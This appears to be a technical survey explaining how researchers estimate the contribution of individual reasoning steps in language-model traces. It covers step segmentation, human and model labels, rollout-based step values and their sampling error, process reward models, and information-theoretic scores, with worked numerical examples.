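# Estimating how much each reasoning step contributes to a language model's answer without step-level labels

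## Reasoning steps, labels and four meanings of contribution

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write an answer, it picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. On a hard question, most current models write a good deal before giving a final answer. They restate the problem, try a calculation, check it and sometimes abandon it. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace. Researchers want to know which parts of it mattered so they can train models on the useful parts, cut the useless ones and judge whether reading a trace is a sound way to monitor a model. Asking people to judge every part is expensive, so researchers mostly estimate each part's contribution by sampling continuations, using the model's own probabilities, or altering the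 trace and checking whether the answer changes.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard explanation of why the written steps can matter. A single pass through the network performs a fixed depth of computation, however hard the question is. Later passes can build on partial results the model has already written, so a model that writes more can compute more. A trace can therefore be part of the computation, but it need not be, because later tokens don't have to depend on any particular earlier sentence.

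Reasoning traces are long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

### Cutting a trace into steps

A step is one unit of a trace, and someone has to decide where each unit begins and ends. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) formalize the usual procedure in *TRACES*, which is to split the trace at every occurrence of a chosen delimiter and call each piece a step. They add that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the goal of the research.

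The vast majority of the literature splits reasoning into steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This is convenient because models produce blank lines anyway, but *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which also splits this way, notes that explicit validation of such rules remains limited. To limit computation, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) caps each trace at 100 steps by merging neighbours, so a trace of 140 paragraphs becomes 60 single paragraphs and 40 pairs.

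Blank lines match the logical steps of a solution only loosely. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions broke into short, logically incomplete fragments while others packed several inferences into one paragraph, so they had a language model re-split the solutions before anyone labelled them. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace in which the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have" form one step and the equation they introduce forms the next. Bogdan and colleagues split at sentences instead, because they consider a sentence more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several inferences.

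A model can also place the cuts. Xiong and colleagues had a language model start a new chunk whenever the purpose of the text shifted, so that each chunk served one purpose, and then trained the reasoning model to segment its own output. *Reasoning Jury* argues that such cuts differ from one run to the next and that the segmenting model may alter the text. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) avoids the alteration by splitting the trace into fragments by rule and asking the model only whether a boundary belongs between them. Rules that take little compute can also come close to a model's judgement. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a parser that looks for transition words matched the cuts of GPT-5 Mini on 91.5% of segments across 545 traces, and nearly all its errors were missed cuts.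 The traces came from one model and the word list was made for that model, and the agreement does not establish that either the parser or GPT-5 Mini found the real steps.

How a solution is split into steps can change which step gets the most credit. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) includes a small problem: find z = 2(u + v), where u = 12 and v = 13. Suppose a model writes "Add first, then double. 12 + 13 = 25. 2 × 25 = 50." Suppose also that its chance of finishing with the right answer is 0.50 before it writes anything, 0.70 after the first sentence, 0.85 after the second and 1.00 after the third, and that each step's credit is the change in that chance. If every sentence is a step, the plan gets 0.20 and each calculation gets 0.15, so the plan gets the most credit. If the same text is split at blank lines instead, and the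 only blank line follows the plan, the two calculations form one step that gets 0.30, more than the plan's 0.20.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) proves that under this scheme the increments always add up to the final outcome minus the initial expectation, so merging two steps adds their credit together. Methods that divide a fixed reward among weighted steps are less stable. *DRACO* (2026) notes that splitting a step of weight *w* in two adds *w* to the sum of the weights, which changes every step's share. Three equal steps, for example, each receive a third of the reward. If one is split, all four resulting steps receive a quarter, including the two that were not split. A contribution score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the trace was divided into steps.

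### Labels for single steps, and why they are scarce

A step-level label is a judgement about one step. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers built to train a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and people marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

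Lightman and colleagues describe the three marks in two slightly different ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral covers ambiguous cases such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct and reasonable, and a positive step must also make progress towards the solution. The difference matters because, under the instructions, a positive mark combines two separate properties, correctness and progress.

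PRM800K has gaps as well. About 95% of its labels come from tasks that ended at the first negative step, so these labels don't cover the steps after a mistake. The solutions are also far from a random sample, because the team deliberately showed labellers wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the collection end correctly.

Few groups have the resources to label reasoning steps by hand. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 500 hours of human labour for 1,860 labelled steps in 200 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, or at least 16 minutes a step. At that rate, a trace of 144 steps would take more than 38 hours, although most sentences in an ordinary trace are surely easier to check than a step in an Olympiad proof. Labelling can also require expertise. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with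 doctoral-level mathematics, added annotators to each solution until three agreed, up to a maximum of five, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions. Model judges can do some of this work. In *GRACE* (2026), they labelled 160,000 traces, while people labelled 437.

Some properties of a step are also harder to label than others. The standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Human annotators for GRACE reached 0.82 on whether a step was faithful to its source text. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a frontier model audited model-made labels of whether a reasoning step supplied useful new information, and the kappa was only 0.12. The tasks differ, and reasoning steps made up a tenth of that audit, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that spending more on labelling would not by itself produce good labels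 of usefulness.

Researchers therefore face one of three situations. Occasionally they have step-level labels and can compare a score with them directly. Formal tools can sometimes supply such labels without human labour. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels errors with proof checkers, but this works only where researchers can translate the steps into a formal language. Far more often, as with most mathematics benchmarks, researchers have only the correct final answer. They can then label each trace right or wrong and ask whether a step made the right answer more likely. For an open research question or an ordinary user's request, they may not have a correct answer either. They must then rely on the model's own uncertainty and on experiments on the trace, which can show that a step changed the answer but not whether the change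 was an improvement.

### Four things "contribution" can mean

Suppose that labels were free. One would still have to decide what to label, because people use "contribution" for at least four different things.

A step may contribute by being correct. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call this validity: the step contains no error, or follows from what came before. A step may also contribute by making a correct final answer more likely, which they call utility. This is usually measured by the step value, the probability that a rollout (a continuation sampled through to a final answer) ends correctly. A third meaning is causal effect, where a step contributes if the model being studied would have given a different answer without it, whether better or worse. Finally, a step may contribute by being necessary, meaning that something would be lost if it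 were removed. A step that only repeats an earlier one is unnecessary, even if it is true.

These four meanings can give different results even in very short traces. In the earlier example, z = 2(u + v) with u = 12 and v = 13, suppose that the model writes the four steps below and answers 52. Suppose also that it could have computed the sum without help, but that it uses whatever sum is written in the trace.

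| Step | Correct? | Raises the chance of 50? | Changes this model's answer? | Loss if removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add u and v, then double. | Yes | Barely | Barely | Little |
| 13 is a prime number. | Yes | No | No | None |
| 12 + 13 = 26. | No | Lowers it sharply | Yes, from 50 to 52 | None; removal helps |
| 2 × 26 = 52. | Disputable | No | Barely; 26 had settled it | None |

The remark about prime numbers is correct but does not affect the answer. The false sum is the worst step in the trace, and it determines the answer. It should therefore rank first if the goal is to explain the model's behaviour and last if the goal is to reward good reasoning. The final step is hard to judge even by the simplest criterion, because its arithmetic is correct but its premise is false. Zheng and colleagues had annotators mark only the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is debatable.

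A step's necessity also depends on the rest of the trace. If a model writes "12 + 13 = 25" and then "so the sum is 25", either sentence can be removed without harming the answer, but removing both does harm if the model needs the sum in writing. A method that removes one step at a time would score both steps at zero.

These distinctions also matter in real traces. Among ProcessBench solutions that reached the correct answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest Olympiad-level set. An outcome label is therefore a poor guide to whether the steps are correct on hard problems, though these solutions came from open models of 2024 and stronger models may do better. Causal effect also varies widely. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in traces that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, then made the model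 continue. It followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The two used different kinds of corruption, but the gap remained when Jia and Mu matched the kinds.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, base a training method on the same observation, that a correct step can be redundant and an incorrect step can support everything after it. They therefore have a language model mark whether each later step strictly requires an earlier one, only gains context from it, or restates it. They measure movement towards the correct answer separately. These relations are hard to judge. Compared with the majority view of three stronger models, the model they chose scored 83 out of 100 on strict requirement, 51 on restatement and 35 on context, on a measure that combines missed and false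 detections.

These meanings are easy to confuse, and two models called "process reward models" can score different things. Pandit and colleagues write that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. That description fits models trained on the results of rollouts, but it is too broad to cover a model trained on PRM800K, whose labels came from people who looked for mistakes.

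### Four quantities from probability theory

Putting a number on any of these meanings requires some basic measures. The examples use the same problem and assume that only two answers are possible, 50 (correct) and 52 (incorrect).

*Probability given a prefix.* A prefix *h* is the question together with all steps up to some point. Write *p*(*a* | *h*) for the probability of answer *a* once *h* is on the page. If the model must answer at once, this is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

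$$p(a \mid h) = \prod_i p(a_i \mid h, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

If the model gives 5 a probability of 1 as the first digit, then gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1, the answer 50 has probability 0.9 and the answer 52 has probability 0.1. The answer distribution is the full list of such probabilities. It may differ considerably if the model can write further steps before it answers, so anyone reporting a figure should state whether the model could do so.

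*Entropy.* This measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

Suppose the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 before it does the sum. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. Entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the correct sum moves the probabilities to 0.9 for 50 and 0.1 for 52, and also if the false sum moves them to 0.1 and 0.9. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it can show that the model has become more certain but not whether it favors the right answer.

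*Kullback–Leibler divergence.* This measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Let *P* be the answer distribution with the step (0.9 and 0.1) and *Q* the one without it (0.5 and 0.5). The divergence is 0.53 bits. It is also 0.53 bits for the false sum, as it should be, because a measure of causal effect should treat correct and incorrect steps alike. The order of the two distributions matters. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the step first, which gives 0.74 bits for the same numbers. The measure also becomes infinite when the second distribution gives zero probability to an answer that the first allows, which can easily happen when both are estimated from few samples.

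*Mutual information.* This is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

$$I(Y; X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the entropy that remains in *Y* once *X* is known, averaged over the values of *X*. For example, in a large batch of problems, half have the correct answer 50 and half have 52. On each problem the model writes a sum, 25 or 26, and the sum fits the correct answer (25 with 50, 26 with 52) nine times in ten. The correct answer has 1 bit of entropy before the sum is known and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the sum carries 0.53 bits of mutual information with the answer. A remark that is the same on every problem carries none. To measure what a step adds to the trace so far, Ton and colleagues use conditional mutual information, *I*(*Y*; *X* | *Z*) = *H*(*Y* | *Z*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*), where *Z* is the trace before the step.

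Mutual information is never negative, even though a single step can push a model away from the correct answer. It also doesn't require the steps to be true. If the model wrote 26 whenever the sum was 25, and 25 whenever it was 26, every sum it wrote would be false, but the mutual information would still be the full 1 bit, because a reader who knew the pattern could recover the correct answer.

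## Scoring a step by whether continuations reach the right answer

A researcher who knows the correct answer to a problem can estimate by experiment how useful a step was. The procedure is to stop the trace after the step, have a model continue from there *N* times, and count the continuations that end in the correct answer. If *M* of them do, *M*/*N* estimates the step value. Doing the same at the point just before the step and subtracting gives the step's contribution:

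$$\hat V_t = \frac{M_t}{N}, \qquad \hat C_t = \hat V_t - \hat V_{t-1}$$

$\hat V_0$ is the success rate from the question alone. If four of eight continuations succeed from the question alone and six of eight succeed after the first step, that step's contribution is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The model that writes the continuations, called the completer, can be the model that wrote the trace or a different one.

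When the completer also wrote the trace, the value before a step is an average over everything the model might have written next. In the earlier problem z = 2(u + v), suppose the model writes the correct sum, 25, nine times in ten and then always finishes correctly. The rest of the time it writes 26 and always fails. The value before the sum is 0.9, so writing 25 raises it by 0.1 and writing 26 lowers it by 0.9. The correct sum may be indispensable, but it scores only 0.1 because the model was very likely to write it anyway. This change in value measures how much better a step is than the model's average next step, not how much the answer depends on it. To measure that dependence, researchers also resample, but they compare whole answer distributions and don't need to know which answer is correct.

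### Soft labels, hard labels and ratios

Work on language models usually traces the method to *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which used it to train a process reward model without human labels. *Math-Shepherd* ran eight rollouts from each step and defined two kinds of label. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both score a step by the value reached after it. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a step's reward as the change in value from before the step to after it, which is closer to what most people mean by a contribution.

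A hard label discards most of the information about progress. Xiong and colleagues point out that it treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives divides the value after the step by the value before it, which gives 5 in the first case and 0.92 in the second, and marks the step as good if the ratio exceeds a threshold. They also try adding a multiple of the change in the best-of-*n* success rate, 1 − (1 − *V*)^*n*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds. With *n* = 4, the rise from 10% to 50% becomes a rise from 34% to 94%, and the fall from 60% to 55% shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points.

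Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question and mark the step as correct if the result is above 0.5. They chose that threshold after looking at 1,000 steps from PRM800K, where some steps that people had marked wrong still led to a correct answer at least once. Because the denominator is the same for every step, the ratio describes the whole prefix and is informative about a single step only if the earlier steps are already known to be sound.

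A ratio is unreliable when its denominator is poorly estimated. If the completer solves a question one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that eight attempts all fail, which leaves the ratio undefined. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues start with 16 rollouts and add more until over ten succeed. They also replace the plain count with a weighted one, which is harder to defend. Each rollout's weight is the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. As written, the formula gives improbable rollouts more weight, although plain sampling already produces rollouts in proportion to their probability.

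### Sampling error

A success rate from a handful of rollouts is a rough estimate. If the true value is *V*, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat V) = \sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}}$$

With 8 rollouts and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18. A step's contribution is the difference between two such estimates. If the rollouts are independent, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.25.

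Few single steps change the chance of success by that much. If a plan raises it from 0.50 to 0.70, eight rollouts before the plan and eight after it would still show no gain, or a loss, about 28% of the time. The opposite error is just as troublesome in a long trace. If 100 steps have no effect and the true value stays at 0.5, on average about four of them would appear to raise the chance of success by 0.5 or more, and another four would appear to lower it by as much. The steps that looked most important in that trace would differ from the rest only by sampling noise.

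Errors in the scores of neighboring steps are also linked, because the estimate at the end of one step is also the starting estimate for the next. If the rollouts after step 5 happen to go well, step 5 gets too much credit and step 6 gets too little, by the same amount. A large gain followed immediately by a large loss is therefore suspect. A researcher needs 200 rollouts from each point to reduce the standard error of a difference to 0.05 when the true chance of success is 0.5 at both points.

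Hard labels behave differently. The chance that at least one of *N* rollouts succeeds is

$$P(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1 - (1 - V)^N$$

If each rollout from a step has a 0.1 chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of 8 rollouts will reach it 57% of the time, and the step will be labeled correct. That label is wrong 43% of the time for a correct step in a hard problem, and 57% of the time for a mistake that the completer can occasionally repair. In either case, two runs of the same completer would agree on the label only about half the time.

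More rollouts make the soft label more accurate, but they also make the hard label more likely to be positive. At 64 rollouts, a step with a true value of 0.1 gets a positive hard label 99.9% of the time. This is probably why the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* matched human marks less well as the number of rollouts grew, after matching on 86% of 160 steps with four rollouts.

### Errors that more rollouts do not remove

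Even unlimited rollouts would measure only one particular completer's success rate. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used two completers, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The two sets of hard labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in solutions with more steps. Some of this disagreement must be sampling error, since two runs of the same completer would also differ.

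A weak completer can fail after a correct step, and a completer that corrects itself can succeed after a wrong one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem from a scoring model trained on rollout labels. The model gave 40 points out of 100 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. It gave 89 to a step that factors 10,101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

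In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied when each kind of failure happens. They ran four completers on the 3,400 human-marked solutions in ProcessBench, with eight rollouts per step, and predicted that the first error was the first step from which no rollout succeeded. They also had each completer attempt each question from scratch 16 times. Predictions that came too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, predictions that came too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, but for the Llama model they were spread more evenly.

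A better model is therefore not always a better completer, because rollouts are informative only when the problem is neither too hard nor too easy for it. A completer that is too weak fails from every prefix, and one that is too strong succeeds from every prefix, even those with mistakes. In both cases the step values barely change, so the contributions are close to zero.

Xie and colleagues call all this label noise, because whether a step is correct does not depend on which model continues from it. As a measure of usefulness, however, a high value after a mistake may be accurate, because the model can recover from the mistake. Using a different model to write the continuations does distort a usefulness score, since the rollouts then measure how useful the step is to that other model.

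Traces that go wrong and then recover are also a problem, because many labelling schemes discard the steps after the first error or mark them all as wrong. Yang and colleagues tested scoring models on two sets of solutions that reached the correct answer, one with no mistakes and one with mistakes that were later corrected. Math-Shepherd's scoring model classified 79% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 27% of the self-corrected ones. A later scoring model from Alibaba's Qwen team classified 98% and 88% as correct, respectively.

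### Measured noise, corrections and cost

Hard labels often disagree with human labels. Xie and colleagues compared the two on the PRM800K test set, using seven models to produce the rollouts, and found accuracies between 61% and 67%. Ding and colleagues counted a whole solution's labels as noisy if they put the first error in the wrong place. By that stricter measure, 56.2% of the data was noisy with Llama-3.1-8B as completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Many of the misplaced errors were close to the true one, most often only a step or two away on questions the completer usually solved.

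Ding and colleagues' SCAN method corrects for the completer's ability by dividing the step value by the completer's success rate from the question alone and capping the result at 1. Suppose a strong completer succeeds 80% of the time from the question alone and 60% of the time after a step, while a weak one succeeds 40% and 30% of the time. The step's corrected score is 0.75 with either completer, so labels from both can go into one dataset. SCAN uses corrected scores only near the predicted error, where the error's exact position is most uncertain, and ordinary hard labels elsewhere. It also keeps only questions that the completer solves reasonably often.

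With these changes, the share of noisy data fell to 19.1% for the Llama model and 29.4% for the Qwen model. Part of that drop presumably comes from excluding difficult questions, which would not help someone who needs to score a trace on such a question. The method also assumes that every step is correct in a solution with a correct answer, so it misses any mistakes in those solutions, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

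Xie and colleagues address self-correction directly. Before counting successes, they use a language model to check whether each successful rollout explicitly revised or rejected the step being scored. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, label accuracy rose modestly, to between 67% and 69%, so about a third of the improved hard labels still disagree with the human ones. The corrected number estimates how often the completer succeeds without having to take back the step, so it is no longer strictly a success rate.

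All of these methods need a lot of compute because they rely on rollouts. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight rollouts each, or roughly 83 GPU-seconds per step. At the same rate, 200 rollouts per step would take about 35 GPU-minutes, and a trace of 144 sentences would take over 80 GPU-hours, which is more than most people will want to use on a single trace.

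Looking only for the first error takes less work. Sun and colleagues do this with a binary search, which tests a point in the middle of the trace and then moves earlier or later depending on the result. They start the search earlier on hard problems, because harder problems tended to have earlier first errors across 22,000 wrong solutions. Their method reduced annotation work by 64% compared with checking the steps in order. But the search relies on values staying low after a mistake, so it can fail when a trace recovers. It also leaves most steps without a value, so it cannot rank them by contribution.

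### Learning step scores from outcome labels alone

Some methods avoid rollouts from each step altogether. The simplest uses an outcome reward model, which researchers train to predict whether a complete solution is correct. If *s* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, training minimizes

$$-\left[\,y\log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right]$$

An outcome reward model can estimate a step's value by scoring the solution cut off after that step. The weakness is that the model was trained on finished solutions but must judge unfinished ones, though it can still do fairly well. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, applied a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model to ProcessBench in this way and obtained an F1 score of 38.9. This score combines accuracy at locating the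 first error in flawed solutions with accuracy at accepting flawless ones. Several process reward models trained on rollout labels scored between 26 and 32, but they were about a tenth of the size.

*FreePRM* (2025) instead copies the outcome label onto every step, according to Zheng and colleagues' survey of process reward models. Many of the copied labels are bound to be wrong, since a failed solution usually contains correct steps. FreePRM therefore lets the scoring model divide its probability among "right", "wrong" and a buffer. Training sometimes adds the buffer's probability to that of the copied label, which reduces the penalty when the model disagrees with the label. If the model gives a step 0.2 for right, 0.3 for wrong and 0.5 for the buffer, and the copied label is "right", the expected penalty falls from 1.61 to 0.98.

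Yuan and colleagues get step scores out of the outcome reward model's own arithmetic. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference and train the other. The reward for a complete solution *y* is the log-likelihood ratio between the two:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π_θ is the trained model, π_ref is the reference and β is a constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.05. Training on outcome labels raises this reward for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. Since the logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, the reward is too, and each step's score is the sum over its own tokens. If the trained model gives "12 + 13 = 25" a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.5, the step scores 0.05 × log 1.6, or about 0.02. If the trained model gives "12 + 13 = 26" a probability of 0.02 and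 the reference gives it 0.10, the step scores about −0.08. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit process reward model.

They also prove what the running total of these scores means. After step *t*, the total equals

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. This quantity lies between the average reward of those continuations, which corresponds to the soft label, and the highest reward among them, which corresponds to the hard label. A large β moves it towards the average and a small β towards the maximum. Suppose two continuations are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. With β = 1 the formula gives 0.62, and with β = 0.05 it gives 0.97, so at the setting Yuan and colleagues chose, the score can behave much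 more like a hard label than a soft one.

Yuan and colleagues argue that hard labels overestimate the value and soft labels underestimate it, so a quantity in between should be more accurate. That conclusion would not follow from these premises alone, even if both held, because a number between two wrong estimates can be further from the truth than one of them. The proof also concerns the *learned* reward and holds for any pair of language models, including a pair whose reward is unrelated to correctness, so the reward's accuracy depends on how well the training worked.

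Yuan and colleagues had each scoring model choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to competition problems written by three different models. A single attempt succeeded 39.1% of the time on average. Their own version of Math-Shepherd raised this to 47.8%, while their implicit models raised it to 48.4% when trained on individual solutions and 50.4% when trained on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation as the implicit model trained on individual solutions. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not help, though Yuan and colleagues caution that noise in those labels or their own choice of algorithm may be the reason.

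However, choosing a good solution does not require accurate scores for single steps. The untrained reference model reached 45.8% as a scorer using only its own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested two publicly released implicit models on ProcessBench, and both scored about 31, far below the 56.5 of a model trained on human labels.

Another approach compares whole traces. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) samples many traces for the same question, selects the successful ones by their final answers, and looks for structure they share. A step gets high confidence if it fits that structure. With z = 2(u + v), nearly every successful trace would contain the sum 25, so a trace with 26 would stand out at that step. The method doesn't need continuations from intermediate points or access to the model's probabilities. It relies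 on the assumption that correct reasoning looks alike, so a sound but unusual step may get a low score, and a habitual remark that appears in every successful trace may get a high one.

### Rollout labels compared with human and model judgements

Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team made the most informative comparison of label sources. They trained 7-billion-parameter scoring models on labels from rollouts, from a 72-billion-parameter model that judged each step, and from people. They tested each scorer on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions.

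| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, with the least data. The Qwen team's rollouts, the model judge and the human labels ranked in the opposite order for choosing solutions. That reversal deserves less weight than the ProcessBench result, because the three scores span only one percentage point and taking the most common of the eight answers scored higher than all three, at 66.2%.

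Rollouts and the model judge can be compared most directly because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels belong to different solutions, so some of their advantage could come from the data. The results also depend heavily on problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, the Qwen team's rollout labels produced a better error-finder than the human labels (74.0 against 68.2), but on the hardest set they produced a much worse one (19.8 against 44.3). We would expect this pattern if the problem is that completers fail after correct steps.

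The difference is clearest in solutions that contain a mistake but still reach the correct answer. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the mistake in 3.8% of these cases on average, and the model trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people had been judging correctness with a predictor of future success. These results therefore do not show that rollouts measure usefulness poorly.

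The same distinction affects how to combine step scores into a score for a whole solution. Multiplying the scores is reasonable if each is the probability that one step is correct, but not if they are step values, because each value already reflects everything before it. A trace whose values rise from 0.70 to 0.85 to 1.00 has certainly succeeded, but their product is only 0.60. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for models trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels.

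They also tried keeping only solutions where the rollouts and the model judge agreed on the location of the first error. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting scorer clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on the judge's labels. With this filter and more data, their final 7-billion-parameter model reached 73.5 on ProcessBench. After filtering, hard labels worked better than soft ones, and the best rule was to mark a step wrong only if all eight rollouts failed. Settings borrowed from the literature may not suit measuring contributions, because the best rule for training an error-finder discards how much each step changes the success rate.

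Later work narrowed the gap to human labels. SCAN reached 59.1 with 197,000 samples and no judge model, slightly above PRM800K's 56.5. Xie and colleagues raised a scorer from 30.4 to 44.3 by filtering out self-corrected rollouts, and to 57.4 by also using the scorer's predictions to revise its training labels wherever the two differed strongly. This revision assumes that a strong difference usually means a bad label. If the scorer has learned a systematic mistake, revising the labels could instead entrench that mistake.

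Direct judgement by a capable model has remained ahead on this test. OpenAI's o1-mini, now an old model, scored 87.9 in the Qwen team's comparison when asked to find the first error. Yang and colleagues found that a scorer trained on a reasoning model's labels picked a correct solution out of 64 candidates 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for one trained on rollout labels for the same solutions. When a strong judge is available, there is therefore little reason to use rollouts to check whether a step is correct. A judge's opinion cannot replace rollouts for measuring how much a step helped a particular model. But scores based on the information a step carries about the known answer have done better than rollouts in some experiments and take far less compute.

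## Measuring the information a step adds about a known answer

A researcher who knows the correct answer can also score a step without sampling any continuations. The researcher has a model predict the correct answer from the text so far, then adds the next step and has the model predict again. If the prediction improves, the step added information about the answer.

Ton and colleagues turned this idea into a method. They fine-tune a separate language model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer directly from any prefix. To make the training data, they cut each trace after every step and attach the correct answer to each piece, with a special token in between. A trace of three steps gives four training examples, because the bare question counts as one. They attach the correct answer even when the trace itself ended in a wrong one. They then run the trained supervisor on new traces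 and record the probability it gives the correct answer at each cut. A step's score is the true-answer gain:

$$g_t = \log q(y^* \mid h_t) - \log q(y^* \mid h_{t-1})$$

Here *y*\* is the correct answer, *h*ₜ is the prefix ending in step *t*, and *q* is the supervisor's probability. The supervisor's prediction loss is the negative logarithm of *q*, so the gain is the reduction in loss.

The earlier example was z = 2(u + v), with u = 12 and v = 13. Suppose the supervisor gives the answer 50 a probability of 0.10 after the question, 0.12 after "Add first, then double", 0.90 after "12 + 13 = 25" and 0.99 after "2 × 25 = 50". With natural logarithms, the three steps score 0.18, 2.01 and 0.10. If the model had written 26 instead of 25 in the second step, and the probability had fallen from 0.12 to 0.02, that step would have scored −1.79.

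Unlike changes in step value, these scores are logarithmic, so a step that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 scores as much as one that raises it from 0.1 to 1. A step can therefore score highly while the correct answer remains very unlikely. For answers of several tokens, Ton and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens. If their logarithms are natural, as is usual, a gain of 0.67 means the typical answer token became about twice as probable.

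### The link to mutual information

Let *Y* be the correct answer and *X*ₜ the prefix after step *t*, both of which vary from problem to problem. If the supervisor's probabilities were exactly right, its average loss would equal the entropy that remains in the answer. The average gain would then be

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_t)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_{t-1})] = H(Y \mid X_{t-1}) - H(Y \mid X_t) = I(Y; X_t \mid X_{t-1})$$

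The first equality follows from the definition of conditional entropy. The second holds because each prefix contains the one before it, so *X*ₜ determines *X*ₜ₋₁. The result is the conditional mutual information introduced earlier.

A single step can have a negative score, although that average is never negative. In the earlier batch of problems, where the model's sum fitted the correct answer nine times in ten, a fitting sum raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. A sum that does not fit lowers it to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average of these scores, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is the earlier 0.53 bits of mutual information.

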